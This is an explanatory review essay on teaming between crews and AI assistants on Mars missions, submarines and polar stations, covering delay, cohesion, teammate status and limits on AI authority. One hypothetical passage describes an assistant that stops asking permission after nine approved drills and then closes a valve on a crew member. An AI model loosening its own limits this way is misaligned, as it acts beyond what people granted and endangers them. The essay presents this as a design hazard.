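# Human-AI teaming in isolated crews: trust, roles and failure on spacecraft, submarines and polar stations

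## Why isolated crews are a special case for AI

An isolated, confined and extreme (ICE) environment is a place where a small group lives and works enclosed, cut off from other people and exposed to danger. The usual examples are spacecraft, submarines and polar stations in winter. Crews in these places have always relied on machines to stay alive, and space agencies now want AI systems aboard to supply some of the expert help that currently comes from the ground. Researchers call a group a human-autonomy team when at least one person and at least one AI agent depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Most research on such teams assumes that the people go home in the evening. ICE crews don't, which changes the consequences of an AI mistake and who can notice it.

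### The three settings

NASA's reference plan for Mars assumes a crew of at least four. The trip usually takes 6 to 12 months each way, and the crew spends either 30 to 50 days near the planet or 300 to 600 days waiting for a fuel-efficient route home. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the radio delay along four possible trajectories leaving Earth in 2039. The one-way delay starts near zero, peaks at 21 to 22 minutes between day 400 and day 500, and stays between 15 and 21 minutes while the crew is at Mars. (Mars can come within about three light-minutes of Earth, but on these trajectories no crew is there when it does.) A crew at Mars would therefore wait at least half an hour for the answer to a question, plus the time people on Earth need to prepare it.

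About every 26 months, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the signal. If contact fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, the blackouts between 2034 and 2049 last 9 to 16 days each. Crews on the short-stay missions have their blackout on the way home and lose contact for 20 or 21 days. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 2-degree limit. With a radio band that works down to 1 degree, the average blackout shrinks to about three days. McBrayer and colleagues note that a relay spacecraft far ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could keep the link open, but would add about five minutes of delay. Money and engineering could therefore shorten the blackouts, but they can't shorten the delay between Earth and Mars.

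A British nuclear submarine carries about 130 people and can stay at sea for six months or more, according to The Economist's *What space, submarines and polar research teach about extreme teamwork*. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, and transmitting can reveal the boat's position, so a submerged crew may receive messages but choose not to answer. The silence is partly tactical, and the captain can break it in an emergency.

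Between 12 and 15 people spend the winter at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the Antarctic plateau. Nobody can reach them from mid-February to mid-November, the nearest station is 560 km away, and the mean winter temperature is −51 °C. For *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed one such crew for ten months. Two members left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements and were replaced, which would have been impossible during the winter closure. The station has a limited internet connection, so a specialist in Europe can advise the crew during the winter but cannot come to help in person.

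Crews described as "isolated" face different constraints. A Mars crew lacks both timely advice and spare hands, while a submarine has plenty of people but may have to stay silent. A finding from one setting therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

### Four conditions that change the work

Suppose the carbon dioxide level in a spacecraft cabin begins to rise. The crew constantly exhale the gas, and in a sealed cabin a machine has to remove it. The cause might be a spent filter, a failed fan, a bad sensor, or four people exercising in the same module. At high enough levels the gas dulls judgement, so the fault impairs the people who have to repair it. Landon, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination*, a review of evidence for NASA, in which some crew members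 suffer more than others and a monitoring tool helps to pick the two who are fittest to do the repair.

If a crew on the International Space Station suspected that an air scrubber had failed, they would call the ground. Landon and colleagues report that astronauts often call even when they have the training and a written procedure, and the specialists they cite judge that crews cannot yet make complex decisions without experts in mission control. Near Mars, a reply could take half an hour or more, too late to stop a wrong first step. An onboard AI would then be the only second opinion available in time. If it diagnosed a bad sensor when the scrubber had failed, no engineer would catch the error while the air got worse. The crew's safety would depend a good deal on whether their trust in the system matched how often it is right.

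Karasinski (2025), summarising delay studies for NASA's Human Research Program, lists two laboratory experiments on communication delay. In the first, from 2007, longer delays predicted progressively poorer performance on a resource management task. In the second, from 2014, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. There was also some sign that teams without a delay were more prone to incorrect repairs, so instant contact may have drawbacks too. Both experiments used laboratory teams who were not in physical danger.

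An isolated crew also cannot replace what it loses. Landon and colleagues expect a Mars mission, lasting up to about two and a half years, to have little or no resupply and possibly no crew rotation. If one of four crew members falls ill, the crew loses a quarter of its labour and perhaps its only doctor. Landon, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *The Behavioral Biology of Teams*, describe such missions as closed systems with tightly coupled parts, where the effects of one unexpected event can spread quickly to everything else, with no outside input to absorb them. An AI aboard is one of those parts. If it goes wrong, the people who could write a correction see the problem twenty minutes late, or not at all during a communications blackout. The crew can switch the AI off, but that helps only if someone aboard still knows how to do its job by hand.

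Isolated crews also live with their colleagues. If an automatic alert traces a carbon dioxide problem to a filter that one crew member fitted badly, the crew will still have it on their minds when they sit down to dinner with that person. In simulated missions of 30 and 45 days at HERA, NASA's habitat in Houston, disagreement about tasks predicted personal conflict the next day. Personal conflict also predicted disagreement about tasks, and a lighter workload weakened this cycle. An AI that assigns work, keeps records or reports errors becomes part of the cycle, even if its designers didn't intend that.

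Fatigue, monotony and friction also build up. *Living on the edge* (2022), an interview study with 24 people who had lived in polar stations, on treks or in simulated missions, reviews the winter-over syndrome, a cluster of symptoms comprising lost sleep, impaired thinking, low mood and tension between people. In Mars 500, a 520-day simulated flight in Moscow with six men, four had performance deficits related to sleep, body clock or fatigue, and the two with the highest ratings of stress and exhaustion accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew perceived. During 45-day HERA missions in which crews slept five and a half hours on weeknights, they communicated less and their shared understanding of the work declined. These conditions make it harder to check a machine's output. Most experiments on human-AI teams use rested volunteers in their first hour or two with the system, so they provide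 little evidence of how the same people would perform months later.

### What studies of all-human crews have found

The evidence that crews wear down over long missions and that their work suffers is weaker than the frequency of the claim suggests. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) covers 72 sources of quantitative research, published up to November 2016, on teams that lived and worked together. Only 11 of these had data on five or more teams in a form that let the reviewers calculate correlations between team properties.

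Researchers had studied cohesion, the tendency of a group to hold together around its work and its members, more than any other team property. In ordinary teams, cohesion and performance are positively correlated. For Antarctic stations, Bell and colleagues estimated a correlation of −0.10 between how compatible members felt and how much they thought their station had achieved, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.28, so the true correlation could be negative, zero or moderately positive. The estimates were clearly positive for firehouses and special operations teams, whose members live together without long isolation.

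Landon and colleagues are more confident. They cite later studies of Antarctic groups and of crews in HERA and HI-SEAS, a simulated Mars base in Hawaii, in which cohesion and performance supported each other over time. On a simulated spacewalk, cohesive HERA crews met all or nearly all their objectives, while crews without cohesion met about half. The difference is large, but it comes from a few crews who stayed for weeks in a building that a doctor could enter if something went wrong, so I would not put much weight on it for a two-year mission.

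Bell and colleagues found that every team with comparable records had reported at least one conflict by the time its mission was 40% complete. They found no consistent support for the "third-quarter phenomenon", the popular idea that mood sinks just after the midpoint. Five crews repeated the same cooperative computer task during their missions. Three performed fairly steadily, one declined throughout, and one dropped sharply and then recovered.

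The Concordia crew fared worse. Over the winter, cohesion and self-rated performance fell, while conflict and loneliness rose. Crew members wore proximity sensors for two weeks at a time, and they tended to report more conflict and suspicion when they spent more time near others. French and Italian members increasingly kept to their own nationality. (The paper's results show daily contact falling between the first month and the ninth, but its discussion describes a rise.) Cantisani and colleagues call their study an "n of 1" at the group level and cite research on three South Pole crews that developed quite differently from one another.

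Cohesion grew during some of the HERA and HI-SEAS missions and shrank at Concordia. The difference might be due to Concordia's longer stay, its real isolation, or chance in a single crew, and a sample of twelve people is too small to tell which. Data from space would help, but researchers have rarely measured teams in flight, and Landon and colleagues say no reliable figures exist for how much team factors affect performance there. Golden, Chang and Kozlowski (2018), in *Teams in isolated, confined, and extreme (ICE) environments*, discuss why the gaps in this research persist.

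Across four 30-day HERA missions, crews got better at a joint piloting task but worse at creative work, ethical decisions and problem solving. This result matters more for AI than the argument over cohesion. If it holds on longer missions, crews will keep their practised routines but become less able to work out an unfamiliar fault, which is the job they have to take over when an AI reaches its limits.

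### Describing an AI's share of the work

A controller that starts a second scrubber whenever carbon dioxide passes a set level is automation, because it applies a rule its designers fixed. An autonomous system selects among courses of action itself and can adapt to circumstances its designers did not list. Many real systems fall between the two. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a field moving from studying automation to studying autonomy. Usage of "team" also varies. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with social bonding added. The definition of a human-autonomy team given earlier requires only interdependence and a shared goal, whether or not the crew regards the AI as a teammate.

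The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages, and the carbon dioxide case runs through all of them:

- Acquiring information: the system reads the gas sensors in every module.
- Analysing it: the system compares the readings with the expected trend and infers that one scrubber is losing capacity.
- Choosing an action: it recommends shutting that scrubber down and starting the backup.
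- Carrying it out: it closes the valves and starts the backup itself.

The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within each stage. It can also change over time. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of work on crews and remote operators, describes designs for navy ships in which support switches between manual, assisted and more automated modes.

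Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the scrubber example, that means knowing that the reading is climbing, that the scrubber and not the sensor is at fault, and that the air will pass the safety limit in three hours. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the task takes up. An AI that handles the whole fault without telling the crew may lower their workload but leave them unaware that a scrubber has failed. Teams can also lose awareness jointly. The maritime review reports that human-autonomy teams scored significantly lower than all-human teams on a measure of coordinated awareness, and links the gap to artificial agents that did not anticipate what teammates needed, especially when something unexpected happened.

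The usual questionnaire for situation awareness is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. In its ten-item form, people rate each item from 1 to 7, and the ratings add up to three totals: the situation's demand on the person's attention (D), the person's supply of attention (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S). Someone with 15 for understanding, 18 for demand and 20 for supply scores 17.

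Most studies measure workload with NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index. It has six scales, usually scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. These choices set the weights for averaging the six scores. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the unweighted mean.

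Both questionnaires record what people believe about themselves. A crew member who has confidently mistaken a failed scrubber for a bad sensor can still report excellent understanding, so some experimenters also pause a simulation and ask participants what is happening. Self-report is even less reliable in a tired crew because, as *Living on the edge* points out, people seldom notice how tired they are becoming or how much their performance has declined.

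## What makes an AI a teammate

A crew and its AI can be called a human-autonomy team whether or not the AI is a teammate. The AI has teammate status when the crew treat it as a member of the team rather than as equipment. Researchers disagree about how a machine could gain that status and whether it should.

People who call an AI a teammate often mean different things. An AI can be a teammate by declaration, because a space agency or a commander names it a member of the crew; by function, because it and the other members depend on each other's work; or by perception, because the people around it come to see it as a teammate.

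An imaginary life-support assistant on a spacecraft carrying four people to Mars will serve as a test case. It monitors the air and water systems, detects faults, works out the likely cause and recommends a repair, which a crew member then does by hand.

### Declaration

Declaring an AI a teammate requires no change to the software and can be done through its name alone. For example, CIMON, the name of an assistant that flew on the International Space Station, is short for Crew Interactive Mobile Companion.

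It is less clear that calling an AI a teammate changes how people see it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a day's work in recruiting or research with help from an AI. One group read a description of the AI as a tool, and the other read a description of it as a teammate. Both groups then rated the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 28 in the tool group and 31 in the teammate group, a difference small enough to be chance, even though the teammate description went beyond the label and showed the AI taking the initiative.

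The roughly 150 people in these groups never used the system, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that existing attitudes to AI outweighed a few paragraphs of text. Astronauts would hear the assistant called a crewmate throughout training, which might have more effect. A better experiment would give two groups the same working assistant, introduce it to one as a crew member and to the other as equipment, and record how often each group questioned it or gave it information. If calling it a crew member matters, the groups should behave differently.

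### Function

The best-known account of what a machine would have to do comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They start with people, and list four requirements for any activity in which several parties coordinate over time:

- A Basic Compact: an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together, to relax short-term goals for the sake of shared ones and to repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out has to signal it.
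- Mutual predictability: each party can anticipate what the others will do.
- Mutual directability: each party can redirect the others when priorities change.
- Common ground: the parties maintain the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other's messages.

The compact would require the life-support assistant to announce when a failed sensor has left it unable to judge the air in one module. Directability would let the commander switch the assistant's attention from a weak scrubber to the oxygen supply during a fire. Common ground would include knowing that somebody replaced a filter an hour ago.

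Klein and colleagues turn these requirements into ten challenges for designers, several of which concern the information a machine gives about itself. In one of their examples, automation compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without alerting the pilots. The pilots learn of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, so they take over late and unprepared. On a spacecraft, a controller that kept speeding up a fan to make up for a clogged filter would hide the problem from the crew in the same way. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

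Adaptable systems are also harder to predict. If the assistant has learned over eight months not to trouble one engineer with minor faults, she can no longer be sure whether its silence means that all is well. Lyons and colleagues warn that with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, the most capable artificial teammates may also be the hardest to understand.

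Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name only two fundamental characteristics. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next (observability), and they must be able to redirect it smoothly (directability). Both requirements are sensible, but a good control panel could meet them. Unlike the Basic Compact, which requires a commitment, they therefore don't distinguish a teammate from well-designed equipment.

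In 2004, Klein and colleagues doubted that any existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter such a compact. At best, they thought, machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice can. Part of their reason was that machines interpreted language too literally. Software has become much better at interpreting language since then, but that doesn't show it can keep a commitment. A system can generate a fluent promise to report its limits and still fail to detect that it has reached them.

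Klein and colleagues' theory could be tested by giving two crews assistants that make identical diagnoses, with only one assistant also warning its crew when it is nearing the limit of what it can compensate for. If the theory is right, the crew without the warnings should take over from its assistant later and make more mistakes, whether or not the crews call the system a teammate.

In a review of experiments, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues set stricter criteria, which McNeese summarises in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. Besides interdependence and a common goal, the criteria require at least one autonomous agent with a unique role in the team and a significant degree of agency, meaning it can act on its own initiative.

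*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* sorts interdependence into four types of differing strength. In pooled work, members do their tasks without interacting. In sequential work, one member waits for another to finish. In reciprocal work, members go back and forth, and in team interdependence they work at the same time and may act jointly. If the assistant diagnoses a fault in the scrubber and the engineer then fixes it, their work is sequential. If the assistant asks her to close a valve, reads the new pressure, revises its diagnosis and asks for another check, the work is reciprocal and looks much more like teamwork.

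The assistant also has a distinct role, in the sense that a person would otherwise have to fill it.

The test case is hard to classify on agency. O'Neill and colleagues use a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything at level 1 to the computer deciding everything at level 10. They count a system as an autonomous agent from level 5, where it proposes an action and executes it if a person approves. An assistant that recommends a repair for the engineer to do by hand is at level 4, where systems only suggest actions, so it doesn't qualify. It would qualify if it were connected to the valves and given an "approve" button, even though its diagnosis, its role and the crew's dependence on it would stay the same. The reviewers draw the line at level 5 because lower-level systems merely react to requests, but this assistant raises faults unprompted, so by that reasoning it should already qualify.

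If the cut-off marks a real difference, people's sense of working with a teammate should jump between levels 4 and 5 and change less between levels 3 and 4. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment with conditions on both sides of the cut-off: agents that offered advice, agents that needed consent, and agents that acted unless a person corrected them.

O'Neill and colleagues also hold that a human-autonomy team exists only if people recognise the agent as a team member, so their definition depends on perception as well as function. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a team more loosely, as people and AI systems that need to collaborate and coordinate, and the life-support assistant easily meets this definition. All 76 studies in O'Neill and colleagues' review used simulations, three-quarters of them of military or emergency tasks. None observed a team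 in the field or people living with the system.

### Perception

Wynne and Lyons (2018), in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness*, ask what leads a person to see a machine as a teammate. Their model has six facets, all of them beliefs about the machine, which may or may not be true. For the life-support assistant they would look something like this:

- Perceived agentic capability: it seems to have some freedom to decide, for example which fault to investigate first.
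- Perceived benevolent or altruistic intent: it seems to care about the crew's welfare.
- Perceived task interdependence: the crew feel that they and the assistant need each other to keep the air safe.
- Task-independent relationship-building: it seems interested in the crew beyond the job, perhaps by asking how somebody slept.
- Richness of communication: its messages carry social and emotional cues as well as readings.
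- Synchronized mental model: it seems to share the crew's picture of the situation and of what should happen next.

In the model, these beliefs depend on both the person and the machine, so two people could reasonably disagree about the same assistant. The model also predicts that the beliefs will affect how people feel and behave toward the machine.

Lyons and colleagues recount three early tests. Workers first described technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third called theirs a teammate. The reasons people gave fitted the six facets well, but many also mentioned "humanness", which could be a seventh facet or just a loose word for the other six.

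The researchers then built a questionnaire by asking 232 US adults online to rate 65 statements about the most advanced technology they used regularly. They kept 49 of the statements after statistical checks. The facets were fairly strongly correlated but not redundant, and the average ratings fell near the middle of the scale. In the last of the three tests, participants read stories about technologies designed to be high or low on the facets, and their scores shifted accordingly. Interdependence, rich communication and a focus on the team were each associated with greater commitment to the technology. These results suggest that the questionnaire measures something consistent, but they do not show that the score would predict anything about a crew eight months into a mission.

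Hoffmann and colleagues also set aside their failed descriptions and looked at how participants themselves saw the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate reported more team cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. But one questionnaire included the statement "the AI and I together form a social unit" and the other "I have a good relationship with the AI", so a high correlation is hardly surprising. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures may capture much the same thing. To find out whether seeing the AI as a teammate helps a crew, researchers would need to measure something else, such as how many of the AI's errors the crew catch.

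People can come to see a computer as a teammate because it functions as one. In a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, some participants worked interdependently with a computer. They saw the computer as more similar to themselves than the other participants did, found its information friendlier and better, and conformed to it more. On a spacecraft, this greater conformity would be desirable only when the computer was right.

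A humanlike manner seems to matter less consistently. Lyons and colleagues contrast Paro, a robotic baby seal that invites affection but has almost no autonomy, with a warehouse cart that plans its own work but has no social features. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies with 1,128 participants who imagined working with an AI. Humanlike cues made participants more willing to collaborate in four of the studies but not in the other two.

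Wynne and Lyons's model suggests a more precise experiment, in which researchers could vary one of the six facets in a working assistant, hold the other five steady, and see whether people's overall sense of having a teammate changes too. If "humanness" is only a label for the six facets together, a humanlike voice should not strengthen that sense once the facets are equal.

Even people who work closely with an AI may not see it as a peer. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, reports that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate and not as a true teammate. That distinction fits a submarine somewhat poorly, because most of the crew are both. A questionnaire that treats the two as opposites will miss cases where people see the AI as a junior member of the crew.

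### The case against the word

Nass later became one of the idea's critics. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Nass compared robots with the requirements for a successful team member identified in research on human teams: shared mental models, a willingness to put the group's needs first, and mutual trust. They argued that because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, they may prove untrustworthy, and people will reject them as teammates. They recommended that designers stop trying to put robots in humans' place and instead have people and machines compensate for each other's weaknesses. Under this approach, the assistant aboard the Mars ship would monitor hundreds of readings around the clock, and the engineer would decide whether a strange smell mattered.

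Wynne and Lyons reply that Groom and Nass judged robots by their objective features, and that people may perceive a robot as a teammate regardless. That's true, but if the crew see qualities that the machine lacks, they have more reason to worry. McNeese gives a better answer, which is that an AI teammate need not resemble a human one, and behaving differently doesn't automatically make it a tool. He suggests teams of people and animals as another possible model. Polar expeditions relied on dogs, even though the dogs didn't know the destination.

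This reply is largely a concession to Groom and Nass, since it also gives the machine a different job from a person's. McNeese accepts that human-AI teams generally perform worse than all-human ones, and blames designers for not building in teamwork behaviours. Groom and Nass would expect the worse performance to persist as long as machines lack the mental models behind those behaviours. Their prediction of rejection needs a long test, because a crew might accept an assistant for an afternoon but turn against it in the fourth month, after it has repeatedly misunderstood them.

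Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the teammate metaphor. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismisses the picture of a human hand shaking a robot's as archaic and wants people to steer AI. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book, he argues that computers are not responsible participants, legally or morally. He prefers to call devices under human control "tele-bots". His keynote, also called *Human-Centered AI*, gives NASA's Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical system as examples.

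He and other critics fear that calling AI a teammate will harm both its design and its use. Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* quotes the complaint that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do distinctively well. The article also reports warnings from Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, that people who treat robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to bear responsibility, and form wrong beliefs about when to use them.

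Lyons and colleagues, who defend the teammate view, compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone flying as a pilot's wingman. The pilot can treat the autopilot as part of the controls because its behaviour is rigid and easy to check. He has to rely on the drone to protect him when he can't supervise it, and they argue that such close cooperation draws on the social habits people use with one another. The life-support assistant is more like the autopilot while the engineer is watching and more like the wingman while everyone is asleep. Shneiderman could answer that sleep is no reason to give up control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from his laboratory, the University of Maryland HCIL, presents his framework for combining high automation with high human control. An assistant could start a backup scrubber at night, wake someone if the air kept getting worse, and let any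 crew member overrule it, which would be much the same design for both sides.

People and AI teammates still differ in their responsibility. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues for judging the collaboration as a whole, since each party can act correctly and the result can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly reports a bad sensor and the engineer correctly replaces it, but neither checks whether the scrubber has failed as well. Examining how they monitor each other would expose the gap without requiring anyone to blame the software. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, separates computational reasoning, where AI excels, from social and moral judgement, where people remain essential.

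So the team metaphor doesn't logically commit anyone to holding a machine responsible. An experiment could test whether it makes people more likely to do so. Participants could see the same assistant make the same mistake, with half told that it is a teammate and half that it is a tool. If Shneiderman is right, the first group should put more of the blame on the machine. To test his claim about design, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same specification for a system, described to one group as a "teammate" and to the other as a "tool". Judges would then compare how much of each design imitates a person.

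Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023) object in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that collaborators have similar standing, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. A machine is in what they call heteronomy, because people choose its ends even though it may have considerable freedom over means. Those people may have different interests from the ones who work beside it. In an ordinary workplace, the employer will probably own the AI "co-worker", which makes it an extension of capital rather than labour.

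On a spacecraft, the agency would own the assistant and could have it record who fitted a filter badly or who is sleeping poorly, then send the records to the managers who choose the next crew. An astronaut who thinks of the assistant as a friend might tell it things she would keep from a supervisor. The "benevolent intent" facet has the same weakness. Lyons and colleagues cite earlier work on automation which concluded that people who credit a machine with good intentions are really crediting its designer.

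Defenders can reply that human teams seldom choose their own ends either. As Lyons and colleagues note, the organisation sets a team's overall objectives, and a human-AI team would inherit them in the same way. This answers the point about ends but not the one about status, because a submariner who doesn't choose the patrol can still object to an order and be held to account for obeying it. Nor does it address the practical worry about openness. An experiment could test that worry by calling the same system a "collaborator" for some participants and a "monitoring system" for others, then comparing how much they disclose to it and how well they remember who receives the data.

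### The life-support assistant by all three standards

If the agency lists the assistant as the fifth member of the crew, it is a teammate by declaration before launch, even if it never diagnoses a fault correctly. Whether it functions as a teammate depends on how the work is arranged. The case is strong if it trades checks and readings with the engineer until they find the fault, and weak if it only prints a recommendation. Crew members may also see the assistant differently. The engineer who spent a night tracing a leak with it might call it a colleague, while the doctor, who only ever hears its alarms, might think of it as equipment, like a smoke detector.

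Trouble can arise when crew members depend on an AI assistant but see it as equipment. Suppose they move the exercise bike into another module and don't tell the assistant, because it doesn't occur to them that it needs this information. Carbon dioxide then rises in that module whenever someone exercises, and the assistant wrongly diagnoses a failing scrubber.

The reverse case is probably more dangerous. The assistant has a warm voice, remembers birthdays and asks how everyone slept, so the crew regard it as one of them. The engineer assumes it would say if it were unsure, as a colleague would. But its designers gave it no way to detect an unfamiliar fault, and it recommends the wrong repair in its usual confident tone. The designers could prevent this by enabling it to recognise and report uncertainty. If they can't, they should at least make its voice less friendly.

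## How an AI's role and authority are set

An AI's role consists of the tasks it does, the decisions it may make alone and the person it answers to. Designers decide some of these when they choose which valves the software can move, and the agency and crew decide the rest in the rules they agree on before launch. Calling the AI a crew member doesn't specify any of them.

In an invented example, coolant with a sharp smell starts leaking into the cabin air on the ship to Mars, and the crew have 30 minutes before they must abandon the module. This version of the onboard life-support assistant controls some of the valves. Closing the valves on the leaking loop may slow the leak and is easy to undo. Venting the loop into space would end the leak, but the crew have no spare coolant to refill it.

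### Dividing the work

The traditional way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In a list published in 1951, Paul Fitts credited people with noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines with responding quickly, doing repetitive work and handling many tasks at once. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a discussion of highly automated warships, Frizell and Weir (2024) find the list remarkably relevant today. But it also counts storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts as a human strength, and a computer loaded with the ship's repair manuals would now do that better than any engineer.

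This method would have the assistant watch the sensors and the engineer decide what to do about the leak. It doesn't specify how she would judge a situation she hasn't been following. The list also compares people and machines in general, so it doesn't account for the state of a particular engineer, who may have had four hours' sleep when the leak starts.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) proposed a different starting point, coactive design, in which designers first work out how the parties to a joint activity depend on each other, then use that to decide which abilities to give the machine. IHMC (2017), the Florida institute behind much of this work, distinguishes required dependencies from opportunistic ones. If the engineer can't find the leak without the assistant's pressure readings, the dependency is required. It is opportunistic if the assistant could find the leak alone but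 would find it sooner if the crew reported where the smell is strongest. A designer who looks only for required dependencies would give the crew no way to report the smell.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, build the method around three properties: observability, predictability and directability. An interdependence analysis begins by breaking the job into subtasks. For each one, the designers ask who can do it and who can support whom. From the answers they derive what each party must be able to observe about the other, predict and redirect. For the coolant leak, the result might look like this:

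| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the leak | The assistant, from gas sensors | Anyone who smells coolant | The crew can see which sensors work, and can report a smell to the assistant |
| Find the leaking section | Neither alone: the assistant compares pressures and the engineer looks behind panels | Each helps the other | The engineer sees which sections the assistant suspects and can order another test; the assistant receives her findings |
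| Close the valves | The assistant by motor, or the engineer by hand | Each can back up the other | The engineer knows which valve will move next and can stop it |
| Vent the coolant | The engineer, by hand | The assistant estimates how much cooling would remain | The engineer sees the estimate and its uncertainty; the assistant gets notice before she vents |

Both Klein and colleagues and Christoffersen and Woods had already asked for these properties in general terms. The analysis specifies them as features an engineer can build and test, such as a display that shows which valve is about to move, ten seconds ahead, and a button that stops it.

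It also keeps alternatives open. Under a Fitts-style division, closing valves is the machine's job, so nobody may think to fit a handle. The third row of the table shows that a handle is worth the added weight because the engineer can still close the valve if the motor jams. A crew that can't replace anyone should also repeat the exercise with the doctor in the engineer's place, since the engineer may be ill.

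An interdependence analysis covers only the subtasks that people thought to list. It shows who is able to perform a subtask, such as venting coolant, but not who is allowed to.

### What the AI may decide alone

A sensible first rule is to automate routine actions within set limits and leave irreversible ones to people. For example, the assistant might close valves on one cooling loop without asking, provided the other loop is running and nobody is working on either, but only a person could vent the coolant.

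Reversibility does not settle every case, though. *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* (Wojdecka, Balint and Platt, 2025) describes experts in space medicine, astronaut training and engineering role-playing medical problems on a Mars mission. In one scenario, an astronaut walking on Mars feels a sharp pain in the hip. The AI agent simplifies its display, gives a painkiller and notifies the rest of the crew. The drug cannot be taken back once it is in the bloodstream, yet few people would want the agent to wait for the crew to discuss it. A workable rule might let the agent give one named drug, up to a dose that the astronaut and the doctor approved before the walk.

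Waiting can also do irreversible harm. After 30 minutes of the coolant leak, the crew lose the module even if nobody has touched a valve. Designers therefore have to weigh the harm of acting wrongly against that of acting late, and should do so before launch, when they can still consult everyone they need.

In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements*, Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) combined earlier case studies of single-pilot airliners and long-distance spaceflight with 12 recent publications. They conclude that people should have the final say, while the AI takes part in decisions and works independently on its own tasks. They also expect the AI to learn its teammates' preferences so that it doesn't keep asking permission for similar tasks.

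That last expectation could loosen the limits without anyone deciding to. Suppose the engineer approves closing the same valve in nine drills, and the assistant stops asking. The tenth time, it closes the valve while the doctor has her arm behind that panel. It would be safer for the assistant to propose a wider permission and for a named person to grant it.

Another of their requirements lets the AI reassign tasks before or during the work and notify people for their "approval or awareness". Someone who has to approve a change can stop it, while someone who is only made aware of it may find out after it has happened. Designers would have to choose between approval and awareness for each task.

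Frizell and Weir approach the limits through the degree of automation. They adapt a six-level scale for cars, which is separate from the ten-level scale that O'Neill and colleagues use:

- Levels 0 to 2: a person is in control, and the automation supplies information (0), handles minor parts of the task (1) or handles significant parts (2).
- Level 3: the automation is in control and a person monitors it.
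- Level 4: the automation runs alone, but only in selected conditions.
- Level 5: the automation runs alone in all conditions.

They advise warship designers to avoid levels 3 and 4 if possible. People are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, so the human safeguard at level 3 may not work in practice. At level 4, a self-driving car can plan to return control at the end of a motorway, or pull over if the driver isn't ready. But a warship's automation may return control just after a missile hits, leaving a complicated emergency to someone who hasn't been following events, is out of practice and has another main job.

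Level 3 can also arise by accident. Frizell and Weir imagine a team in which each operator controls one part of a system. Designers automate two of those jobs to save staff and leave one operator watching both. Each automated station may look fully autonomous in its own design drawing, but the two together create a monitoring job. A crew of four who look after air, water, power and navigation could easily end up with several such jobs each.

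Their paper argues from known human weaknesses and reports no experiment of its own. Its advice is hard to follow on a Mars ship. At levels 0 to 2, someone would have to stay in control of the air system while the others slept. Level 5 means accepting occasional failures with no human rescue, because they are rare enough or the ship can manage without the system. Few crews would accept that for their air supply. Some level 4 automation therefore looks unavoidable, and it is more tolerable when faults develop slowly. An engineer with three hours before carbon dioxide passes the safety limit has time to work out what is wrong, but with 30 minutes her position is closer to the warship operator's.

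The operator would benefit from practice, because a system that works alone nearly all the time gives her little experience of the job. This is one of Frizell and Weir's objections to level 4. The crew could switch the automation off for an hour each week and run the cooling loops by hand, though this would take up some of their time.

### Handover, override and disagreement

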